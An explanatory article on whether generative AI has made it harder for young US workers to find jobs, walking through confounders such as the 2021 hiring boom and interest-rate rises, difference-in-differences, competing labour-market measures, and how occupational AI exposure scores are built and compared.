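# Has AI made it harder for young workers to find jobs? Job-finding rates, the 2021 hiring boom and remote work

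## The claim and the events it must be separated from

Young people in the United States have had a harder time starting a career since generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, came into wide use after late 2022. Many recent graduates blame AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent graduates, meaning people aged 22 to 27 with a new bachelor's degree or higher, at 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

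Economists have been testing the narrower claim that generative AI has made young workers less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations. An occupation's exposure is how much AI can do or speed up its tasks, or how much people already use AI for them. Software developers and customer service agents rank high on most measures, while construction workers and home health aides rank low. "Young" usually means aged 22 to 25.

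This claim is causal, so testing it means comparing actual hiring with the hiring that would have happened without generative AI, which nobody can observe. The claim could be true without mass layoffs or even a weak economy. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, lower than a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). The most discussed evidence is also a comparison. Using payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present this figure as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect.

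### Why hiring first, and why beginners

An employer who needs fewer people can dismiss some of them or stop replacing those who leave. Not replacing people is cheaper and draws less attention, and it can reduce staff quickly. In October 2026, 2.1% of US workers quit their jobs (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). At that monthly rate, an employer who replaced nobody would lose more than a fifth of its staff in a year without dismissing anyone. Waiting also suits a manager who does not know what AI will be able to do next year, since a postponed hire is easy to make later. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hires than in layoffs.

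A hiring freeze mainly hurts people who need a job, such as a 23-year-old starting out, and has little effect on a 45-year-old who already has one. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who leads the payroll study, made a similar point to NPR. He said that companies often cut junior roles before others when they pull back, which was one of his two reasons why beginners would suffer first. This reason isn't specific to AI, because any slowdown would produce the same pattern by age.

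His other reason is specific to the technology and depends on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) defines codified knowledge as formal and documented, the kind people learn from courses, textbooks and written procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, from mentors and from dealing with real situations repeatedly. Because language models learn mostly from text, they have taken in a great deal of what a new graduate brings to a job and much less of what a colleague with fifteen years in the trade knows. For example, a junior accountant can recite the rule for booking a lease but may not yet know, as a senior accountant does, which client's figures need a second look.

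The argument also applies to tasks. Employers have traditionally given beginners routine research, first drafts and simple analysis, which a more senior person can check quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating these tasks, which used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive. If so, firms have less reason to hire beginners and more reason to keep their existing staff.

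AI could also plausibly have the opposite effect, by supplying the know-how that beginners lack and so making them worth hiring sooner. In the experiments that SIEPR reviews, less experienced workers often gained the most from AI tools. The effect on their job prospects depends on whether the tool helps beginners do a task or does it for them, and on demand. If cheaper work brings in enough new customers, an employer may want more beginners even though each of them gets more done.

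Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure an occupation's codified knowledge by how much formal education it requires, supplemented by subjects such as mathematics and law. They measure tacit knowledge by required work experience and on-the-job training, supplemented by skills such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. An occupation that scores high on codified knowledge is therefore, almost by construction, one that employs graduates, so anything else that hurt graduates in these years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

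### What else happened between 2020 and 2026

The job market also changed for reasons other than AI. In April 2020, as the pandemic shut businesses, US payrolls fell by 20.5 million and unemployment reached 14.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — April 2020* (2020). Employers then rushed to hire. Job openings rose from 7.2 million in January 2021 to 11.4 million in December, according to the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2022), and some firms later decided that they had hired too many people. Meanwhile, much office work had moved to employees' homes, and part of it stayed there.

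On 16 March 2022 the Federal Reserve (2022), the US central bank, raised its target for short-term interest rates to between 0.25% and 0.5% and said it expected further increases. This was the first rise since 2018 (ABA Banking Journal, *FOMC*, 2022). Higher borrowing costs discourage firms from expanding, and they affect some kinds of firm more than others. The job-openings rate, which is openings as a share of all filled and unfilled jobs, peaked that month at 7.5% in Irwin's figures. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025).

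Economists describe the market that followed as "low hire, low fire". The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially put the monthly hiring rate (new hires divided by employment) for January 2022 at 4.3% and the layoff rate at 0.9%. By October 2026, Irwin reports, the hiring rate was 3.4% and the layoff rate 1%. The layoff rate had hardly changed, but the hiring rate had fallen by about a fifth. Such a market is harder on people looking for their first job than on people who already have one.

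Interest rates levelled off and then fell until the Federal Reserve (2026) raised them on 16 September 2026, the first increase in three years according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026). The dates below are counted from the release of ChatGPT.

| Event | Date | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic job losses | April 2020 | 31 months before |
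| Hiring boom | January to December 2021 | 22 to 11 months before |
| First rate rise; peak in job-openings rate | March 2022 | 8 months before |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | |
| Low hiring, few layoffs | 2023 to 2026 | the years after |
| Rates rise again | September 2026 | 46 months after |

A comparison of 2021 with 2024 covers the end of the hiring boom, the interest rate rises and the arrival of ChatGPT. Yearly figures cannot separate the first rate rise, in March 2022, from ChatGPT's release that November.

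The release date is also a poor guide to when AI could have begun to affect hiring. SIEPR points out that the models of 2022 had limited abilities, and that by 2024 they were far more capable and firms used them much more. A fall in hiring that began in mid-2022 is therefore harder to attribute to AI than one that began in 2024. The possible causes should also produce different patterns over time. If the hiring boom was the cause, the decline should stop once hiring returns to its pre-boom level. If interest rates were the cause, it should ease some time after rates fall. If AI was the cause, the effect should grow as more firms use it.

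### Comparing changes between groups

In economics, a confounder is a rival cause that affects the outcome and is also correlated with AI exposure. A shock that cut hiring equally in every occupation would make it harder for young workers to find jobs, but it could not explain why exposed occupations did worse than others. The interest-rate rises could explain the difference if they hit exposed occupations harder. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises the argument that they did: exposed occupations are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates.

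The standard tool for dealing with shocks common to all occupations is difference-in-differences. It takes the change over time in one group and subtracts the change over the same time in a comparison group:

**Difference-in-differences = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monthly hiring rate for young workers falls from 5.0% to 3.5% in exposed occupations and from 6.0% to 5.2% in the others. The changes are −1.5 and −0.8 percentage points, so the difference-in-differences is −0.7 points. The subtraction removes the 0.8-point fall common to both groups, whatever caused it.

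Whether the remaining 0.7 points measure the effect of AI is another matter. The change in exposed occupations consists of AI's effect plus whatever would have happened there anyway. If AI leaves the comparison group alone, the change in that group is only what would have happened anyway. Subtracting one from the other gives:

**Difference-in-differences = effect of AI + (change exposed jobs would have had without AI − change in comparison jobs)**

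The method works only if the bracket is zero, meaning that without AI, the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is the parallel-trends assumption. The groups can start at different levels, as they do in the example. But suppose the 2021 boom had raised the starting rate by 0.5 points above normal in exposed occupations and by only 0.1 points elsewhere. Then the end of the boom would explain 0.4 of the 0.7 points, and AI could account for at most 0.3.

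Nobody can check the assumption directly, because no data set shows the years after 2022 without AI. Researchers can look in earlier years for a pre-trend, a divergence between the groups that began before the supposed cause. If exposed and other occupations were already diverging in the spring of 2022, ChatGPT did not start the divergence, though AI might still have added to it later. Finding no pre-trend before November 2022 would support the assumption but not prove it, because another shock could have arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT. The earlier years also include a pandemic and a hiring boom, which makes it hard to tell what the normal relationship between the two groups was.

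*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the change in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. This removes the effect of anything that hit exposed occupations equally at every age, as a slump in finance might, but not of causes that hit young workers in those occupations harder. Remote work may be one such cause, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. A general hiring freeze may be another. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people who do them first enter the labour market at 22 or later, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown could hit this group harder for that reason alone.

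Even a sound negative estimate means only that exposed occupations did worse than the comparison group, not that fewer young people have jobs. AI may also affect the comparison group. If a graduate can't find work as an analyst and takes a warehouse job instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, so the gap between them grows by two jobs even though only one person is affected.

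### The positions, and the order of the test

Brynjolfsson told NPR that AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story". The Harvard economist David Deming puts more weight on remote work, and Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet point to interest rate rises. According to CIO Dive, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis stress the general decline in job openings, which they think demand for AI skills has made worse. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago argues that if AI were replacing beginners, the firms that use it most should be hiring fewer people, and he does not see that in the data.

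To judge between these explanations, we first have to choose which outcome to measure, because job finding, hiring and employment can move differently, and then decide which occupations count as exposed to AI. Those two choices determine the results from household surveys, and then from payroll and government records. The next choice is the base period, the earlier period with which later figures are compared. A comparison that starts at the peak of the 2021 boom is likely to find a fall whether or not AI had any effect. Remote work is the next alternative explanation to rule out, followed by interest rates, education and weak hiring overall. Humlum's objection needs a separate test that compares firms that use AI with firms that do not.

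## Choosing what to measure: job finding, hiring or employment

Researchers use the phrase "job-finding rate" for quantities that differ by a factor of ten. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report average monthly rates of 24% to 28% for workers at four levels of AI exposure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports about 2% a month for young workers entering less exposed occupations. The figures are compatible because the two rates are calculated differently. Ahn and Carollo divide the number of unemployed people who find work by the number of unemployed people. Anthropic divides the number of people aged 22 to 25 who start a job in a given group of occupations by everyone of that age, including people who already have a job or don't want one. A better name for Anthropic's measure is the job-start rate.

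Other studies look at hires, employment or unemployment, each with its own numerator and denominator.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Job-finding rate | Unemployed people who move into work within a month | Unemployed people |
| Job-start rate | People in an age group who begin a new job in a given set of occupations in a month | Everyone in the age group |
| Hiring rate | New hires in a period | Employment |
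| Separation rate | Workers who leave or lose their jobs in a period | Employment |
| Number of hires | New hires in a period | None |
| Number employed | People in work at a given time | None |
| Unemployment rate | Unemployed people | Employed and unemployed people together |

A graduate who moves from one bank to another counts as a hire and adds to the job-start rate, but she does not affect the job-finding rate because she was never unemployed.

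### Who counts as unemployed

The official unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), in which the Census Bureau interviews a sample of US households every month. Under the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. People are unemployed if they had no work that week, were available for it and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. Sending an application counts as looking, but reading job advertisements or taking a training course does not. People awaiting recall from a layoff count as unemployed even if they have not looked for work. Everyone else without a job is outside the labour force.

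Under these rules, the unemployment rate can fall even when nobody has found work. Suppose that of 100 young people, 80 have jobs, 10 are looking and 10 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 10 out of 90, or 11.1%. If four of the job seekers stop looking, it drops to 6 out of 86, or 7.0%.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also count graduates who say they want a job but are not actively looking. This adds nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate. But the usual unemployment rate still seems to capture most of the recent deterioration. According to CIO Dive, Rodgers and Kassens found that the employment rate of 18-to-24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, and that most of the fall appeared as higher unemployment.

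Anthropic chose unemployment as its main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one, whereas extra openings in a related role may offset a fall in job postings. That is a good reason to use unemployment to measure hardship, but it is a poor measure of access to particular occupations, since an accounting graduate who works ten hours a week in a café counts as employed.

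### How unemployment rises without extra layoffs

Treat the labour force as a fixed number of people, of whom a share *u* are unemployed. Each month a share *s* of those in work lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed, and a share *f* of the unemployed find work. Unemployment is steady when the flow in equals the flow out:

**s × (1 − u) = f × u**

Collecting the terms in *u* gives s = (s + f) × u, and so:

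**u = s / (s + f)**

With a monthly separation rate of 1% and a job-finding rate of 30%, unemployment settles at 0.01 / 0.31, or 3.2%. If the job-finding rate falls to 25% and the separation rate doesn't change, unemployment settles at 0.01 / 0.26, or 3.8%. The average spell of unemployment, which is one divided by the monthly job-finding rate, lengthens from 3.3 months to 4. In a labour force of one million, about 6,200 more people are out of work at any time, although workers are no more likely than before to lose their jobs. About five-sixths of the increase happens within six months.

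Employers' hiring figures would show the fall in job finding only briefly. In the first month, hires from unemployment drop from about 9,700 to 8,100. But the pool of unemployed people then grows until 25% of it is about 9,600 hires a month, almost as many as before. The hiring rate returns to 1% of employment, even though each job seeker's monthly chance of finding work is still 25% instead of 30%.

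The same fall in job finding raises unemployment more in a group whose members leave jobs more often. With separations at 3% a month, unemployment would rise from 9.1% to 10.7%, an increase of 1.6 points instead of 0.6. If young people change jobs more often than older people and spend time unemployed in between, their unemployment will rise more in any hiring slowdown, even if their chances of finding work fall no further than anyone else's. A larger rise in youth unemployment therefore doesn't by itself show that employers have cut back on beginners in particular.

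The formula fits the data fairly well. In Ahn and Carollo's least exposed group, an average of 2.0% of workers became unemployed each month between January 2012 and May 2026, and 27.7% of the unemployed found jobs. Those rates imply an unemployment rate of 6.7%, and the actual average was 7.6%. For the most exposed group, rates of 0.8% and 24.4% imply 3.2%, compared with an actual 3.7%. The most exposed workers took longer to find jobs but had lower unemployment because they became unemployed less than half as often. Low unemployment in exposed occupations therefore does not mean that jobs there are easy to get.

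The formula omits movement into and out of the labour force, which matters a great deal for people starting their careers. A graduate looking for her first job becomes unemployed without having left or lost one. In *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) use a fuller version with three states (employed, unemployed and outside the labour force), with two flows into unemployment and two out of it. They attribute the recent rise in long-term unemployment almost entirely to slower exits, especially into jobs.

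The CPS does not directly measure the average length of a completed spell of unemployment, because interviewers do not ask people how long it took them to find a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes duration figures for people who are still looking.

### Following people from one month to the next

To calculate a job-finding rate, researchers need to know the same person's employment status in two consecutive months. Someone who was unemployed in May and employed in June counts as having found a job. Researchers can track people this way in the CPS because households stay in the sample for four months, leave for eight and return for another four. Each month, a quarter of the households are due to leave before the next, so researchers can link at most three-quarters of the people. *Linking and the CPS*, a guide from IPUMS, which distributes the data, describes an identifier that links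 each person's interviews. A stricter version also requires sex and race to match and age to change as expected.

Interviewers do not follow people who move out of a household, according to training slides from IPUMS. This is a particular problem for data on the young. A graduate who lives with her parents while looking for work, then moves to another city to start a job, drops out of the sample just as she becomes employed. If people who move are more likely than others to be starting a job, linked interviews understate job finding among the young. The measured trend will also be wrong if moving for work has become more or less common.

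Flows calculated from linked interviews also don't add up to the published changes in employment and unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing the flows continuously in 1952 and later developed methods to reconcile them with the published changes. Its flow series now goes back to 1990.

Errors in individual interviews distort measures of change much more than measures of level. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 young people start a job in June, and that in May interviewers wrongly listed 10 employed people as jobless. May's employment rate is off by only one percentage point. But if June's answers are correct, those 10 people also appear to have started jobs, which raises the count from 20 to 30. With the same error every month, a true fall in starts from 20 to 16, or 20%, would look like a fall from 30 to 26, or 13%. Constant errors therefore hide part of a decline, and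 errors that change over time can create a false one. Anthropic similarly warns that surveys may measure job transitions less accurately than other outcomes.

Small samples also make job-finding rates hard to measure. The CPS covers around 100,000 people, according to *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis by Atkinson and Yamco. People aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9% of the labour force, few of them are unemployed, and researchers divide those few by AI exposure. If 100 linked people remain in one such group and their true job-finding rate is 25%, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points either way. A fall from 30% to 25% would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

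Atkinson and Yamco deal with this by averaging over twelve months. In the example, that would cut the margin to about 2.5 points if every observation came from a different person. In practice the margin would be somewhat larger, because the same people appear several times. But a twelve-month average would not fully reflect a sudden change in November 2022 until October 2023, which makes it hard to tell whether a fall began before or after the release of ChatGPT.

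Averaging over a full year also removes seasonal swings, which are large for this group. Fairlie and Wu find that unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. Anyone using monthly figures should compare one summer with another.

### The last job or the next one

The CPS classifies unemployed people by the last job they held. Beginners often have never had a job, or their last one had little to do with the work they want. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never gets to work as a programmer because of AI. The survey lists her under her most recent job, which might be a summer job in a shop, rather than as an unemployed programmer.

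About 10% of unemployed people have no exposure score because they list no occupation or a military one. Ahn and Carollo first try to fill the gaps from the same person's other interviews, but about 55% of new entrants to the labour force still have no score. Ahn and Carollo assign them the average score of people with the same education and demographic characteristics who worked in only one month of the survey.

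This guess affects a large part of the recent change, since people without scores account for 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in unemployment between November 2022 and May 2026. Ahn and Carollo find that including or excluding these people makes no material difference to their conclusions. But those conclusions cover workers of all ages, and new entrants presumably make up a larger share of unemployed 22-year-olds, so the finding is less reassuring for young workers. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, exclude new entrants before sorting workers by their current or most recent occupation, so their exposure results leave out people looking for a first job.

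Classifying people by their last job shows whether those who used to do exposed work have more trouble finding any job, while classifying them by the job they enter shows whether fewer people are getting into exposed work. If a laid-off programmer becomes an electrician, job finding rises among people from exposed occupations, but the new job is in an unexposed one. A waiter who becomes a financial analyst moves the other way, from an unexposed occupation into an exposed one. AI could close exposed occupations to beginners without lowering the job-finding rate of former programmers, provided that other employers hired them.

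A measure based on the next job needs a different denominator, because the CPS classification doesn't show which occupation people hope to enter. Anthropic divides by everyone in the age group. Atkinson and Yamco also calculate a rate for people who have just entered the labour force: the share who find work in a given group of occupations in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. This comes closer to a new graduate's experience, but it leaves out anyone who finds a job in the second month of looking.

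Ahn and Carollo face the same difficulty in estimating the number of job seekers per vacancy. They divide the unemployed among occupations according to which occupations unemployed people found work in over the previous 12 months. If employers stopped hiring programmers, this method would gradually count fewer people as competing for programming jobs, no matter how many still wanted one.

### When the hiring rate recovers but hiring does not

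Employers' records avoid many of these problems, because employers know whom they have hired. The official hiring rate comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which covers about 21,000 establishments. For November 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) initially reported 5.1 million hires, or 3.2% of employment, and the same number of separations. The BLS's *Data Definitions* counts transfers from a firm's other locations and workers recalled after a layoff of more than seven days as hires, so not every hire is an unemployed person finding work.

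JOLTS has no demographic information, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out, so it cannot provide a hiring rate for 22-to-25-year-olds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate one from payroll records. They count a hire whenever a firm's records include a worker who wasn't there the month before, then divide twelve months of hires by headcount twelve months earlier. This gives an annual rate, which is not comparable with the monthly JOLTS figure.

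Any hiring rate becomes misleading when employment shrinks. In the invented example below, a group of firms starts with 1,000 young workers. Each year 30% of the firms' young workers leave, and the firms hire 300 replacements. The firms then cut hiring to 240 a year and keep it there.

| Year | Workers at start | Hires | Leavers | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 30.0% |
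| 1 | 1,000 | 240 | 300 | 24.0% |
| 2 | 940 | 240 | 282 | 25.5% |
| 3 | 898 | 240 | 269 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 848 | 240 | 254 | 28.3% |
| Eventually | 800 | 240 | 240 | 30.0% |

The hiring rate returns to 30% even though the firms never hire more people than they did in the first year of the cut, because employment falls until 240 hires are enough to replace everyone who leaves. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds the same effect in actual hiring data. The hiring rate of young workers in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025 because employment had fallen.

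The number of people employed has no denominator that can shrink, and in the example it stays permanently lower. But it responds more slowly than hiring, and it also falls when more people leave their jobs. In a narrow age band, it also falls as workers age out. Roughly a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 in any year, so employment in the group drops quickly if employers stop hiring, even when nobody quits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured ageing out of the group and switching between occupations, and found that neither accounted for the gap between more and less exposed young workers.

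### Matching the measure to the claim

If the claim is that young people who want work are waiting longer for it, the right measure is the job-finding rate of the unemployed, alongside a separate rate for people entering the labour force. For claims about hardship, it is the unemployment rate, preferably including people who want a job but have stopped looking. For the claim that fewer young people work in exposed occupations, the number of young people employed in those occupations is enough. The claim that employers are replacing their existing young staff also requires evidence that separations have risen.

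The hiring rate is useful for comparing employers of different sizes, or for tracking hiring over periods short enough that employment has hardly changed. Over several years, the number of hires is a safer measure, though it too can fall just because there are fewer people in the age group.

The job-start rate is the best test of whether AI has made young workers less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, because it accounts for the size of the age group and classifies people by the work they enter. But a fall in that rate does not prove that employers turned applicants away. Anthropic notes that the young people who did not start jobs in exposed occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

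## Deciding which occupations count as exposed to AI

To compare exposed occupations with others, researchers first have to score every occupation's exposure to AI. Most start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated 19,265 of these tasks in 1,016 occupations. Their scores are still the most widely cited, according to Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*.

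### From a list of tasks to a score

For each task, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as unchanged if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task scores 1 if the model alone can save that much time, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called β (beta), is the weighted average over its tasks, with tasks that O\*NET labels "core" counting twice as much as "supplemental" ones.

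Take an invented occupation, claims assistant at an insurance company, with four tasks:

| Task | Type | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | Core | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check claims against company records | Core | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Inspect damaged property | Core | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Summarise meetings | Supplemental | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted ratings add up to 4 and the weights to 7, so β is 4/7, or 0.57. Because a task that takes half as long with AI still needs a person, a β of 0.57 does not mean that AI could do 57% of the job, let alone that 57% of claims assistants will lose their jobs.

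The score is also the same for every claims assistant. If trainees write the letters and senior staff inspect the property, the trainees are more exposed, but both get 0.57. Studies that use β can therefore show that young people in exposed occupations fared worse than older colleagues, but not whether the young people's tasks were more exposed.

The ratings are judgements. Eloundou and colleagues collected one set from people and another from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the two sets matched only about 66% of the time. The sets agreed more closely when the researchers averaged the task ratings for each occupation. They also acknowledge some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers, which they attribute to not weighting tasks by their importance to the job.

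The ratings are also old, and assume a model that could read at most 2,000 words and had no information about recent events. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer models rate the tasks again, assuming an AI system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The new ranking of occupations was close to the old one (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical order), but some occupations moved a long way. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

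### What people use AI for

β measures what AI could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Anthropic's alternative, observed exposure, adds records of how people use its Claude models. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, the study behind Anthropic's job-start rate, calculate it in four steps:

1. Keep only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0.5 or 1.
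2. Of those, count only the tasks for which people use Claude often enough at work. The minimum is 100 observations, or about 0.0025% of traffic, according to Mouchel and colleagues.
3. Give a task full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude assists a person. A task done both ways falls in between.
4. Average the results across the occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

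For the claims assistant, with invented usage figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Task | Share of time | Feasible? | Enough use? | Type of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters | 40% | Yes | Yes | Assistive | 0.20 |
| Check claims | 30% | Yes | No | – | 0 |
| Inspect property | 20% | No | – | – | 0 |
| Summarise meetings | 10% | Yes | Yes | Automated | 0.10 |

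Observed exposure is 0.30, about half of β. In practice, the gap is often wider. By Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, AI could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic puts Claude's coverage at 33%. Part of this gap arises because the formula gives assistive use only half weight. The rest reflects tasks that people rarely or never give to Claude. For example, the 2023 ratings treat authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it.

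Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives and, at 67%, data entry keyers. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders.

Observed exposure covers only one company's models, so a zero may mean that nobody does the task with AI, or that people do it with ChatGPT or a specialised legal or medical product. Claude's users are also far from typical workers. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app and 52% of its business traffic, but only 3.4% of US employment. Anthropic's formula uses the number of conversations only to check whether a task reaches the minimum, which should limit the distortion. But a task still scores zero if the people who do it mostly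 use other AI products.

The first step also carries over the mistakes in the 2023 ratings. A task that Eloundou and colleagues rated 0 adds nothing to observed exposure, however often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks make up only about 3% of Claude usage, so the effect is small for now.

### Automating a task or assisting the worker

The half weight in Anthropic's formula depends on whether use is automated or assistive. In automated use, a person hands over a task and takes the result, or passes error messages back to the model until the work is done. In assistive use, the person stays involved by revising a draft with the model, asking it to explain something or having it check finished work. Anthropic calls these "automative" and "augmentative" use, and has Claude sort conversations into the two categories.

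Assistive use makes up just over half of conversations in Claude's consumer app, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research* page, while automated use dominates when companies connect their own software to Claude. A measure of exposure based only on the app would therefore miss much of the automation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations separately by each type of AI use instead of combining them in one score. This lets them test whether the type of use matters. They find that it does in their payroll data, where young workers' employment fell in occupations whose AI use is mainly automated.

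The labels describe what happens in a conversation, which is only a rough guide to what happens to jobs. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, give the example of a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. If AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, the firm may give her some of her colleagues' work and let one of them go. AI has then assisted the worker whose tasks were exposed, but a colleague has lost a job. If the less skilled colleagues are beginners in another occupation, researchers studying exposed occupations would look for job losses in the wrong occupation.

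### Why studies compare groups of occupations

Nobody knows how exposed an occupation must be before hiring changes. Anthropic cites theoretical work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment might respond only once AI has reached every task in a job. Other research it cites suggests that a higher average exposure score reduces demand for workers, but the effect can be weaker when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. In either case, a rise in an occupation's score from 0.2 to 0.3 need not have the same effect as a rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

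Many studies therefore rank occupations by exposure and compare groups, assuming that any effect will appear first among the most exposed. Eckhardt and Goldschlag use quintiles, five groups with equal numbers of occupations. So do Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose headline figure of 19% compares the top two quintiles with the other three. The number of workers in each quintile varies, and in November 2022 the top two held about 57% of the 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll sample.

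Ranking occupations also avoids having to choose how high a score must be to count as exposed. This matters because the level of β depends on an arbitrary choice to give half credit to tasks that AI can speed up only with extra software. Suppose that AI alone can speed up half of one occupation's tasks and cannot speed up the rest even with extra software, while every task in another occupation needs extra software. Both score 0.5, but the scores would be 0.5 and 0 if tasks that need extra software earned no credit, and 0.5 and 1 if they earned full credit. When Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit from 0 to 1 using the original ratings, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. Ranking does not fully solve the problem, because the credit can also change the order of occupations, as it does in the example.

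Anthropic compares the top quarter with workers who have zero coverage. This gives a sharper contrast than comparing the top group with everyone else, because it keeps partly exposed workers out of the comparison group. But it leaves out everyone in between, and it compares programmers with cooks and bartenders, whose working lives differed from programmers' in many ways long before ChatGPT.

### Does the choice of measure change the answer?

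Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, ran the same tests with five measures from four papers. Their main measure, from 2021, is based on a survey of about 2,000 online gig workers, who judged how AI applications relate to the abilities that jobs require. Another is based on a comparison of job descriptions with the text of AI patents. The other three use ratings by people, GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, based on a rubric like the one Eloundou and colleagues used.

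They found no sign that AI had affected the labour market. On their main measure, unemployment in the most exposed quintile rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025, compared with 0.94 points in the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or changing occupation more often than before. Unemployment rose slightly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not they were exposed. Results were broadly similar on the other measures, except for a small difference on the two rated by language models, where unemployment rose by 0.2 and 0.3 points more in the top quintile than among everyone else. The GPT-4 ratings showed this difference, but the human ratings from the same paper did not.

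Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five alternatives to β. With each one, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 10% to 13% from November 2022, while it grew in the least exposed quintiles. Three of the five are versions of the same index, so together they are weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used that index as their main measure, so the choice of index cannot explain why the two studies reached opposite results. The more likely reasons are that Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data end about a year earlier and that they mostly study unemployment, with figures for the young that leave out anyone who has never had a job.

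Other comparisons are more worrying. Lund and colleagues report that when three newer models applied the 2023 rubric, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between them. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* reports that when researchers linked such ratings to local employment data, higher exposure predicted job losses with one model's ratings and job gains with another's.

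*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric and got much steadier results. Three recent models rated nearly 18,000 tasks, and their rankings of occupations correlated at about 0.97, although one model's average score was noticeably higher than the others'. The instability therefore seems to come partly from the 2023 rubric, not just from using AI as a rater.

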